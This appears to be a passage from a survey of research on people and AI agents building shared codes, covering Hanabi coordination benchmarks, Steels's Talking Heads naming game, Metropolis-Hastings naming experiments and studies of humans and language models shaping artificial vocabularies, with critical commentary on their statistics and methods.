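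Training with varied partners does not supply this knowledge either. Hu and colleagues trained a population of agents on Hanabi but did not get good cross-play. They later found this unsurprising, since a population can agree on one of the nine identical levers as easily as a pair can. Gupta's team succeeded with a population that also learned from human captions. All the methods they compared in tests with people used such captions, so their method's advantage is evidence that varied partners add something to human data, not that they can replace it.

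Testing all these methods with people on one task would be expensive. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) offer a cheaper alternative, in which agents play Hanabi with networks that imitate people. The researchers first trained these networks to predict human moves from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games, then improved them through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the human style. They keep the networks on their own server, so that nobody can train against them, and let each entrant play 1,000 registered games. They also released a deliberately small set of 3,079 human games for training.

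The first entries included a population method, Off-Belief Learning, the language model DeepSeek-R1, and an agent trained to play well with an imitation of people. Dizdarević and colleagues conclude that current methods still have significant difficulty producing partners compatible with people. But their standard is demanding, because the imitations were built entirely from the games of an online community that follows a published set of conventions, and whose members averaged 23.4 points in the released two-player games. An agent could do badly with these imitations and still be a reasonable partner for someone from a board-game club, who may never have seen those conventions.

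Recent studies with live players have also looked at whether people like their artificial partners. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (2025) found that a team's final score in Hanabi only weakly predicted how much the person liked the agent. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026), 94 people played two rounds with another person and two with each of two artificial agents, to help develop questionnaires about how cooperative a partner seems. Fukushima and colleagues also cite a 2021 experiment by Siu and co-workers in which people preferred hand-written agents to learned ones, although scores were similar with both. The drop in score may therefore measure only part of what people lose when they play with a learned agent.

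## People and machines agreeing on names

The trained agents that played Hanabi with club members had stopped learning before the games began, so people had to do all the adapting. A code can also develop while a person is taking part. Human languages change to suit the people who learn and use them, and researchers hope that a code shared with a machine would change to suit both its users. Words that people can't remember and distinctions that the machine can't perceive would fall out of use. People and language models have shaped vocabularies together in this way, as *Shaping Shared Languages* reports, but roboticists were trying it long before that with much simpler programs.

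### The naming game

In a naming game, two players build a vocabulary by talking about things that both can see. Each player keeps a list of words and what they might mean, with a score for every pairing that reflects how well it has worked. A round goes like this:

1. The speaker picks an object and says the word with the highest score for it, or makes up a word if it has none.
2. The hearer points to the object it thinks the speaker means.
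3. If the hearer is right, both players raise the score of the word and lower the scores of its rivals, such as other words for the same object.
4. If the hearer is wrong or doesn't know the word, the speaker points to the object. The speaker lowers the word's score, and the hearer adds the word to its list if it is new.

Steels (2015), in *The Talking Heads experiment*, describes a rule of this kind. With a step of 0.1 and scores between 0 and 1, it becomes:

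- after a success, used word: s → s + 0.1, and each rival: s → s − 0.1
- after a failure, used word: s → s − 0.1

Suppose a person and a robot are looking at a ball and a cup, and the ball is the target three times in a row. The robot has made up the word "tiko" for it, and the person calls it a "ball". New words start at 0.5.

| Round | Speaker and word | Result | Robot's scores | Person's scores |
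|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | tiko 0.5 | ball 0.7 |
| 1 | Robot: "tiko" | Person points to the cup | tiko 0.4 | ball 0.7, tiko 0.5 |
| 2 | Person: "ball" | Robot doesn't know the word | ball 0.5, tiko 0.4 | ball 0.6, tiko 0.5 |
| 3 | Robot: "ball" | Person points to the ball | ball 0.6, tiko 0.3 | ball 0.7, tiko 0.4 |

The numbers can stand for how ready someone is to use a word, although people don't keep exact scores. After three rounds both players prefer "ball", and every further success widens its lead. But if the person had tried "tiko" in the second round, the robot would have understood it and used it again in the third, and "tiko" would have ended up ahead for both.

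A person can take part from the beginning because, unlike in the training of neural agents, a single round can add a word or change which word a player prefers.

### What the Talking Heads had to learn

Steels and his colleagues at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris and the Free University of Brussels built a public version of this game in the late 1990s. Each robot was a movable camera with a computer, a loudspeaker and a microphone. Two robots faced a white board covered with coloured shapes. The players were programs that travelled over the internet from one pair of cameras to another, so a large population could share a few robots.

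The Talking Heads played a harder version of the game, in which words named properties instead of objects. If a speaker says "kazozo" and then points to a green triangle on the left, the word could mean "green" or "left" or several other things. The hearer has to guess and may learn the wrong meaning.

The agents, which were not neural networks, started without any words or categories and had to develop both. The researchers programmed the rules of the game, the scoring, the pointing and the software that divided a camera image into objects. They also decided what the agents would measure about each object, such as its horizontal position, height, area and amount of red.

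The agents made categories by dividing the range of a measurement in half. For example, an agent could divide horizontal position, scaled from 0 to 1, into a left half and a right half, and later divide the left half again at 0.25. In a simulated scene with a triangle at 0.167 and a rectangle at 0.789, the first division is enough to tell them apart. An agent made more divisions when it often failed to distinguish objects, and removed categories that it rarely used or that rarely helped. It also preferred categories for which it had a successful word, so its vocabulary influenced which distinctions it kept.

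Pointing was critical because it was the only way for agents to find out what a word referred to. In the first days of the experiment, the agents failed to settle on a vocabulary, and the team discovered that the hearer's software for recognizing where the speaker was pointing did not work at all. A successful vocabulary began to form within hours of the repair, though the team had also simplified the scenes and fixed other errors, which may also have helped. A similar problem arose in London in 2000, when underground trains shook the cameras out of alignment and success rates dropped again.

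### Four months in public

The first public run opened at an exhibition in Antwerp in June 1999, with further cameras in Brussels and Paris. Anyone with internet access could create and name an agent and choose which sites it would visit. Users could look at images from its past games and teach it words for what they saw, and the agent might then pass those words on to others. The software also let a person take an agent's place as speaker or hearer.

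The website showed which word an agent had used and which object it referred to, but not the word's meaning, because the team wanted users to work out the language themselves. Steels gives no figures on how well they did. In 2000, one user complained on the project's forum that they couldn't understand the distinctions the agents made. Another replied that it helped to wait about 50 games and then look at the successful words, and that these usually described properties rather than shapes.

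Over four months, the agents played 400,000 games, and the population grew to just under 2,000. In about the first half of these games, the success rate was generally between 70% and 80%. The chance level varied with the number of objects in the scene and was 33% with three objects.

The agents produced about 8,000 words, most of them short-lived. Eight words accounted for about 80% of use:

| Meaning | Word |
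|---|---|
| top | gorewa |
| bottom | down |
| left | wogglesplat |
| right | sesubipu |
| red | rouge |
| green | kazozo |
| blue | wegirira |
| light | empty |

Even an established word could mean different things to different agents. For some, "down" meant the whole lower half of the scene, while for others it meant only the lowest quarter or eighth. These differences persisted because the meanings often identified the same object.

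### How much people influenced the vocabulary

Three of the eight most successful words, "down", "rouge" and "empty", are English or French, so they very probably came from users. "Wogglesplat" probably did too, because the agents built words from random syllables, and the ones Steels quotes, such as "xagadude" and "nibidesu", alternate consonants and vowels, which "wogglesplat" does not. That would mean people supplied half of the eight words, though the words did not always keep their usual meanings. The agents used "empty" for light colours.

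On 30 June 1999, Steels wrote to his team that the word "green" apparently meant red, so he was teaching his own agents to use "rouge" instead. He added that he didn't know whether anyone could influence a vocabulary once it was firmly established. "Rouge" did prevail, but other French speakers may also have taught it. The word was also introduced early. Five days before Steels's message, there were only 34 agents from 18 users, so each user had far more influence than later, when there were almost 2,000 agents.

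Real words did not always win. The made-up word "wogglesplat" beat the French "gauche" and the German and Dutch "links" as the name for "left". "Droite", French for "right", sometimes referred to things at the bottom before it settled on the far right. Steels explains that words from people tended to shift like this because users didn't know which meanings their agents attached to them. A user who taught "droite" for an object in the lower right corner could not tell whether the agent had noticed that it was on the right or that it was low.

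The clearest case of human influence came in 2000, when a group of students from the University of Hull tried to take over the vocabulary at the Paris site. They taught all their agents the same words and sent them there together, at one point filling 16 of about 20 places. One of them wrote on the forum that they had a usable language in less than two days. Another claimed that five of the ten most successful words, and nine of the top 20, were theirs. One student also estimated that a group can generally spread its words when it makes up more than 60% of the agents at a site. These are the students' own reports, but Steels confirms that the strategy worked. Other users taught their agents obscenities, which spread in the same way to exhibitions that schoolchildren were visiting. The team temporarily suspended the experiment and added restrictions.

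So people could introduce words, and a coordinated group could dominate a site. It is harder to tell how much an ordinary user mattered. Steels tracks the frequencies of words and meanings over time, but he doesn't report what share of taught words survived or how that compares with invented ones. There was also no comparison population without human teachers. His success rates cover the whole population, with no separate figure for games in which a person was the speaker or hearer. He regrets that the effort of keeping the installations running prevented better data collection.

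### A robot dog's first words

A person can have much more influence when there is just one robot to teach. In *AIBO's first words*, Steels and Kaplan used AIBO, Sony's robot dog, to study how a first vocabulary could develop through social learning. They programmed the robot to play language games, and it had to acquire the words and the categories behind them.

Steels and Kaplan compared this with other ways of learning and concluded that the alternatives fail because they either produce categories that are useless for communication or depend on information the learner would not have. For example, a robot that sorts its camera images by similarity alone might group a ball with a cup because both were in shadow. Learning from labelled images would avoid this mistake, but somebody first has to establish which part of each image the label refers to. In a language game, the person can direct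 the robot's attention to an object and correct the robot when it is wrong. In *The role of language in learning grounded representations*, Steels also argues more generally that language gives a learner feedback and narrows down the many ways the learner could divide up the world.

This comparison is about what helps a robot learn words that its teacher already knows, so the experiment is closer to teaching than to negotiation. It does not show what would happen if the robot had useful distinctions of its own to contribute.

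### Accepting or rejecting a name

Okumura, Taniguchi and their colleagues study a naming game in which two players look at the same object, the speaker proposes a name for it, and the listener accepts or rejects the name. The listener already knows which object the speaker means, so it doesn't have to guess. The players also give each other no feedback, unlike in the referential game (*Recursive Metropolis-Hastings naming game*).

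In this version, known as the Metropolis-Hastings naming game, each player privately sorts the objects into categories and learns which names tend to go with which category. The listener accepts a proposed name s* in place of its current name s with probability

r = min(1, P(c | s*) / P(c | s))

where c is the category in which the listener has put the object, and P(c | s) is the listener's estimate of how often objects named s belong to that category. If the new name fits the listener's category at least as well as the old one, the listener always accepts it. If it fits half as well, the listener accepts it half the time.

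The listener can accept a name that fits its own evidence worse because the rule combines that evidence with the speaker's. Suppose names A and B are equally common. The speaker's evidence makes A four times as likely as B, so the speaker proposes A 80% of the time and B 20%. The listener's evidence favours B, with P(c | A) = 0.3 and P(c | B) = 0.6.

- A listener that currently uses A hears B in 20% of rounds and always accepts it, so it switches with probability 0.2.
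- A listener that currently uses B hears A in 80% of rounds and accepts it half the time, so it switches with probability 0.4.

The listener is twice as likely to switch away from B as from A, so in the long run it uses A two thirds of the time. Someone who could see both players' evidence would also give A a probability of two thirds, because 0.8 × 0.3 is twice 0.2 × 0.6. A listener that accepted every name would use A 80% of the time, which reflects only the speaker's evidence.

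This works in general because the speaker's evidence determines how often it proposes each name, and the listener's evidence determines how often it accepts. Neither has to tell the other what it saw. The method comes from the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a probability distribution that is hard to calculate directly. The guarantee applies only in the long run, and only if both players follow the rules.

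### Whether people follow the rule

Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2023), in *Metropolis-Hastings algorithm in joint-attention naming game*, first tested the rule on ten pairs of people. The partners sat in separate rooms, saw the same 15 coloured circles and sorted them into categories labelled A to E. They then took turns proposing names. The researchers estimated r for every proposal from the listener's own categories and fitted a straight line to the decisions:

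probability of accepting = a × r + b

Someone who followed the rule exactly would have a = 1 and b = 0, and someone who ignored it would have a = 0. The result was a = 0.51 and b = 0.48. People therefore accepted nearly all the names whose acceptance probability under the rule was 1, but also about half of those whose probability was near 0. The rule still predicted their decisions better than four alternatives, including a constant acceptance rate.

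A simpler habit could explain much of this. When the speaker proposes the name the listener already uses, s* and s are the same and r is exactly 1. Almost anyone would accept such a name. If people always accepted their own name and accepted other names half the time at random, the line would also rise from about 0.5 to 1. None of the four alternatives was a rule of this kind, so it is uncertain how closely people weigh a name that differs from their own. A better test would leave out the rounds in which both players already agreed.

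### A partner that sees colour

Okumura, Taniguchi and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Creative Learning via Metropolis-Hastings Interaction between Humans and AI*, then replaced one of the people with a computer and gave each side only part of the information. The objects were ten notched circles from three overlapping groups, and they differed in lightness, colour, size and notch angle. The person saw the circles in grey, with their lightness, size and notch angle visible. The computer received numbers for lightness and colour only, so neither side could recover the three groups alone.

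The computer's model represented each category as a cloud of points with a centre and a spread. The researchers fixed this form and the three available names, A, B and C, in advance. In each session, the computer learned from scratch where the clouds lay and which names went with them.

Participants first sorted the circles by themselves. They then played 20 rounds, in each of which the two sides named all ten circles, for a total of 200 proposals. The person was always free to accept or reject the computer's names. The computer treated the person's names in one of three ways:

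- It accepted each name with probability r.
- It accepted every name.
- It rejected every name.

The researchers recruited 90 people on CrowdWorks, a Japanese website for paid tasks, and analysed data from 69, with 26, 20 and 23 in the three groups. They excluded people who had been inactive or had not followed the instructions, for example by never changing a category or a name. These exclusions are understandable, but they may have removed some people who paid attention and found the computer's suggestions unhelpful.

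Two measures show how well the pairs did. The first, the adjusted Rand index, compares a set of categories or names with the three true groups. It is based on how many pairs of circles both groupings put together or keep apart, and it is 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match. The second, agreement, compares the names each side used in the last five rounds with those chosen by a model that has both views. It runs from 0 to 1.

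| Measure | Accepts with probability r | Accepts all | Rejects all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person's categories, start | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| Person's categories, end | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Computer's names, start | 0.06 | −0.04 | −0.06 |
| Computer's names, end | 0.61 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Agreement, person | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Agreement, computer | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

The strongest result is that the computer's agreement score was much higher when the computer used the acceptance rule than when it rejected everything (p < 0.0001), so the computer's names clearly contained information from the person. The names also matched the true groups better (0.61 compared with 0.40), but this difference is less certain. Its p-value is 0.017 after correction for the three comparisons on that measure and 0.075 after correction for all 15 in the study.

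Most of the improvement in the computer's names did not depend on the person. Their score rose from near 0 to 0.40 even when the computer rejected all of the person's input, because it was also learning from its own measurements.

### What the person gained

Okumura and colleagues write that the pairs categorized more accurately after interacting, but the people themselves improved very little. Their scores rose by 0.05 with the partner that used the acceptance rule and by 0.08 with the one that accepted everything, and fell by 0.03 with the one that rejected everything. The differences between the groups' final scores were not significant (p = 0.053). People whose partner used the rule finished 0.17 ahead of people whose partner rejected everything, but about half of that gap, 0.09, existed before the game began.

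This computer partner's names ended up closer to the true groups than people's own categories did, so people would, on average, have sorted the circles better by copying those names. They could not have known this, because nobody told them whether a name was right.

The study also does not show that the acceptance rule is better than accepting everything. The computer scored somewhat higher with the rule on both measures, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.17 for matching the true groups and 0.23 for agreement). With groups of 26 and 20 people, the study could have missed a real advantage. The researchers intended the computer that accepted everything to represent ordinary teaching, in which information flows only from person to machine. But that computer still proposed names based on the colours it measured, and the person could accept them, so information could flow in both directions.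 This may be why the condition did so well.

The partner that rejected everything is also a poor comparison because, as Okumura and colleagues acknowledge, people may have become frustrated with it and stopped trying. A partner that accepted names at random, as often as the rule does on average, would show whether it matters which names the computer accepts.

When people judged the computer's names, the fitted line had an average a of 0.65 and b of 0.20. They accepted about 20% of the names that the rule would reject and 85% of those it would always accept. When people judged each other's names, the figures were 48% and 99%. People may be more sceptical of a computer than of another person, or they may have had more reason to disagree because the computer saw different things. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell which. The objection about names the listener already uses also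 applies here.

The same ten circles appeared in every round, so participants could have memorized a name for each one. There was also no final test in which one side used a name to tell the other which new circle it meant. The scores therefore can't be compared with the accuracies of people who read a trained agent's tokens or drawings, and it is unclear whether the person and the computer had agreed on three categories or only on names for the ten circles.

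## People and language models shaping an artificial language

In the naming game with coloured circles, the person and the computer could exchange only three fixed names. A language model, a network trained to predict text from a vast amount of human writing, can also make up words and alter them. In *Shaping Shared Languages*, people and a language model started with the same list of nonsense words and changed it by using it. The researchers compared the results with the same game between two people and between two copies of the model.

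### Twenty-seven pictures and some nonsense words

Each picture showed one, two or three copies of a shape. There were three shapes and three colours, which made 27 pictures. Each game started with a new set of random words, such as "watopo" and "pikuku", so the word for two blue shapes gave no clue to the word for three. People could type only certain letters, which kept them from writing English.

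Thirty of the 45 participants played in pairs, and the other 15 each played with the model. All of them were told that their partner was a person. A session lasted about 70 minutes:

1. Each person studied the words for 15 of the pictures, seeing and guessing them twice and then typing them from memory.
2. The pair played four rounds of a referential game, each with 30 turns. The sender saw the target and typed a word, and the receiver picked one of four pictures. The players swapped roles, so each of them named every picture once per round.
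3. Each player named all 27 pictures, including the 12 they had not seen before.

By the end of the study phase, people in the human pairs guessed the right word 47% of the time but typed it correctly only 10% of the time. They knew very little of the original language when the game began, so they had to build most of their vocabulary while playing.

### A vocabulary inside a prompt

The researchers used Meta's Llama 3 70B without retraining it. They listed the vocabulary in its prompt, the text that a model receives before it responds. Each line gave a picture's shape, colour and number, followed by its word. To make the model name a picture, the program ended the list with a line that lacked the word, such as "shape 1, green, three", and the model filled in the most likely continuation. When the model was the receiver, each line began with the word. The program tried all four candidates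 as endings for the last line and chose the one to which the model assigned the highest probability.

The list was the model's only memory of the game. New words replaced the old ones during play, and a 1 or 0 next to each word showed whether the last attempt with that picture had succeeded.

The method probably made the game harder for the mixed pairs, because whenever a picture was the target, the program removed its line from the list and the model had to work out the word from the other 14. Suppose that a person always calls two green shapes "pikuku", and that no other word resembles it. A human partner can memorize this, but the model can't, because the line is missing whenever those shapes are the target. If all the words for green things contain "pufe", however, the model can infer what a new word with "pufe" in it refers to. The method therefore favoured structured words, and it withheld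 the target's word, which the model could have been given.

The missing line could also have revealed the answer, since the three distractors were still on the list. The paper doesn't report whether the model used this clue, but the mixed pairs failed too often for it to have done so consistently.

### How often the pairs succeeded

The results for two models come from an earlier experiment by Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024), reported in *Searching for Structure*. A random guess would be right 25% of the time.

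| Players | First round | Last round | Last round, chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 52% | 80% | 0.73 |
| Two models | about 70% | about 75% | about 0.67 |
| Person and model | not stated | 66% | 0.55 |

Human pairs improved significantly (p < 0.001). Model pairs did well from the start but did not improve significantly, and in some games their accuracy dropped sharply. Mixed pairs improved steadily over the rounds, although the paper gives only one number for them, apparently for the last round. The researchers suggest that mixed pairs might have done better with more time.

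The 66% result is far above chance, with a 95% confidence interval of about 57% to 75%. It is 14 points below the result for two people, a difference that would have a p-value of about 0.03. The abstract describes communication as reliable in all three conditions, but that seems too strong for pairs that were wrong a third of the time.

As in the two-picture games, sharing a single distinction helps the receiver a lot. Suppose a receiver understands only the part of a word that gives the number of shapes. Of the 14 possible distractors, four show the same number as the target. If the program picks three of the 14 at random, the receiver will be right about 63% of the time. A receiver who understands two of the three properties will be right almost 90% of the time. An average mixed pair may therefore have had dependable words for little more than one property. But the pairs' scores had a standard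 deviation of 16 points, so some pairs must have shared much more.

### Comparing the vocabularies

The researchers measured the words that players produced in the final naming task in several ways:

| Measure | Example of a high value | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of unique words | 25 different words for 27 pictures | 0.84 for people, 0.62 for models; mixed pairs closer to people |
| N-gram diversity (variety of letter strings) | "watopo" and "pikuku" have no letter strings in common | Higher for people; mixed pairs closer to people |
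| Word length | "wipupitite" instead of "wipi" | Longer for models; mixed pairs closer to people |
| Homonymy | "nu" can mean blue or green | Higher for models than for mixed pairs |
| Synonymy | "nu" and "ka" both mean blue | People seem to introduce it |
| Word-order freedom | "nupepi" and "pepinu" both mean two blue shapes | Higher for people; mixed pairs similar to people |
| Topographic similarity | "sunupepi" means two blue shapes and "sunupitite" means three | Lower for mixed pairs than for models |

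Topographic similarity is the degree to which similar meanings have similar words. To calculate it, the researchers take every pair of pictures, count the properties the two share, and compare this with the number of letter changes needed to turn one word into the other. In all three conditions, pairs of players whose words had higher topographic similarity communicated better. More structured vocabularies also had higher generalization scores (r = 0.83 for human pairs), which measure whether players give new pictures words that resemble those for similar familiar pictures.

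People didn't always create the kind of structure the measures are designed to detect. Some repeated a word to show number, as in "pufepufe" for two green shapes. The researchers call this arguably not compositional, because it would be impractical for large numbers. But it is a good solution for numbers up to three, since a new partner could probably understand it without explanation.

### Whether the mixed vocabularies were more human

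The claim that mixed pairs' vocabularies were more human-like than model-like rests mainly on word length, the share of unique words and the variety of letter strings. People and models differ clearly in the share of unique words (0.84 and 0.62, p = 0.005), but the mixed pairs' values appear only in a chart. With 15 pairs per condition, a moderate difference between mixed and human pairs could easily have gone undetected.

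Some of the likeness may also arise simply because one player in every mixed pair was a person. If the measures average both players' words, half of those words came from a human. Separate results for the model's words would show how much they had changed.

The researchers conclude that the models were more flexible partners than the people. That fits how the prompt works. The model continues whatever pattern it finds in its list, and the pattern becomes more human as a person's words enter the list, while people can only use words they remember. The model could adapt in this way without taking its partner's needs into account. Comparing it with a model whose list never changed would show how much the model's adaptation helped, as opposed to people learning its habits.

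The pairs still communicated less well than two people, so they had not become more human-like in every important respect. The experiment also did not test whether the new words would work with anyone else. Asking a newcomer to read a mixed pair's final vocabulary would have tested how well it suited people more directly than comparing word lengths did.

### Words that no longer distinguish meanings

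The vocabularies that models developed with each other contain many duplicates. Kouwenhoven and colleagues print the one with the highest topographic similarity among their 15 games. In it, "pepi" means two and "pitite" means three, while "ginu" or "gini" stands for shape 2. These are all the words for shape 2:

| Number | Orange | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | ginusu | ginisu | ginisu |
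| Two | ginupepi | ginupepi | ginupepi |
| Three | ginupitite | ginupitite | ginupitite |

The words indicate shape and number but almost nothing about colour. The vocabulary has 15 different words for 27 pictures. Researchers call such a vocabulary degenerate because some of its words no longer distinguish between meanings.

Suppose a person has learned all these words perfectly and has to choose between two orange, two green and two blue copies of shape 2. The sender types "ginupepi". The word doesn't indicate colour, so the person has to guess and will be right a third of the time, even with more practice. When it is the person's turn to ask for the blue pair, they have no word for it either.

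The vocabulary would also be confusing to learn. For shape 1, "sunu" usually goes with blue and "sutu" with green, but either word can go with orange. For shape 3, both "wipi" and "wipu" occur with blue. A learner who noticed the pattern for shape 1 would reasonably expect a similar one elsewhere and not find it.

Yet these duplicates cause few errors in the game. If the program drew distractors at random from all 27 pictures, someone who knew the vocabulary perfectly would still be right about 93% of the time, because two pictures that differ only in colour seldom appear together. Developing words for colour would therefore have helped the models little. The researchers also consider this explanation, along with the possibility that the instruction to communicate successfully was too weak. Duplicates would cause many more errors if distractors often differed from the target in only one property.

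### Passing the language from model to model

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also studied what happens when models pass a language on. They ran six chains of eight generations each. In each generation, two models learned a vocabulary, played the game and named all 27 pictures. The next generation then learned some of those words. Similar experiments with people include the chains of learners whose 27 words shrank to a handful.

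The languages quickly became easier to learn. Models in the first generation often failed to reproduce a word even though it was in their prompt, but after one generation, the models' answers were much closer to the original words. But communication did not improve. The average share of unique words in the final naming task fell from 0.71 to 0.52, or from about 19 different words to 14, and the words became longer.

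A language with fewer distinctions is easier to reproduce but conveys less. Codes trained with a complexity penalty show the same trade-off. In experiments with people, a need to communicate usually keeps words distinct. These models still lost words, even though they played a communication game in every generation.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that duplicates may reinforce themselves. The model always gives its most likely answer. Once it has used "ginupepi" for two different pictures, the word appears twice in its list and becomes a more likely answer for the next picture. A setting that allows less likely answers might slow this down. Models also have no difficulty remembering or producing long words, so nothing pushes them towards short ones.

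The researchers' choice of which vocabulary to pass on may also have contributed to the loss of words. Each generation inherited whichever of the two vocabularies had the higher topographic similarity, a measure that doesn't penalize duplicates much. The vocabulary with "ginupepi" had the highest score of all, though it had only 15 words. The evidence for the loss is rather thin, since it comes from six chains and has a p-value of 0.046.

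A human partner might stop the decline by adding a syllable for colour when "ginupepi" fails. The higher share of unique words in mixed pairs is consistent with this, but nobody has run a chain in which people and models take turns. Such a chain could show how often a person has to take part to keep the words distinct.

### Mixed pairs that speak English

No one seems to have replicated the mixed-pair experiment with artificial words. In several later studies, people and models formed conventions in ordinary English, which they already shared.

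In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, 2026), players described ten abstract figures to each other over 50 turns. Accuracy rose from 81% to 93% for pairs of people, from 56% to 99% for pairs of GPT-5 copies, and from 54% to about 70% for mixed pairs. People mostly compared the figures to things, such as an ice skater, while the models relied much more on geometric shapes. When the researchers instructed GPT-5 to write short, human-sounding descriptions, mixed pairs did slightly better, but still much worse than pairs of people.

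Jones and colleagues describe their mixed pairs as failing, while *Shaping Shared Languages* presents a similar accuracy as a success. Its 70% accuracy, with ten figures to choose from, is a chance-corrected score of 0.67, which is higher than the 0.55 that Jones and colleagues report for mixed pairs with artificial words. The verdicts differ because Jones and colleagues compare mixed pairs with pairs of the same kind, while *Shaping Shared Languages* considers whether mixed pairs can communicate at all. The findings are compatible, since in both experiments the mixed pairs learned something but did worse than pairs of people.

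Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, had players match pictures of baskets over four rounds. Only human pairs improved. When GPT-5.2 described the baskets to a person, accuracy started at 85% and fell by about 15 percentage points per round. It fell partly because the model sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order, so the decline doesn't show that people misunderstood its words.

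Training can make a model better at forming conventions. Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) had models practise with each other and trained the speaker to prefer the shortest description that worked (*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*). In later games about photographs, the trained model shortened its messages to human listeners by 41% while the listeners' success increased by 16%. Rewarding success alone made messages longer. The model was always the speaker, so it didn't have to learn any conventions from people.

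### What the model already knew

Llama 3 had several advantages that agents trained from scratch lack. It received each picture as text, with the colour given as "green" or "blue", so it already divided the pictures the same way as its human partner. The researchers had also given both players the same starting words. And the model had learned from human writing how to continue a regular list, so it could pick up a new word from a few lines.

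The mixed pairs' 66% result is therefore weak evidence of how well people could read a code invented by agents trained from scratch, or build one with them. A useful intermediate test would replace "green" in the prompt with an arbitrary number, or give the model only the pictures. If mixed pairs still did well, their success would depend less on the categories people had supplied.

People may not understand a model's invented words even if the model learned from human text, either. In the experiment where GPT-4o invented one-word names for flags, Carmeli and colleagues also tested models that had not seen its list of words. Another copy of GPT-4o found the right flag 71% of the time, compared with 43% for people and 24% to 48% for three other models. Those three had also learned from human text, so the copy probably did better because it was the same model or because it was better at the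 task in general. The people in that test had to interpret each name without practice, whereas those who played with Llama 3 had four rounds to learn what a word meant and suggest a better one.
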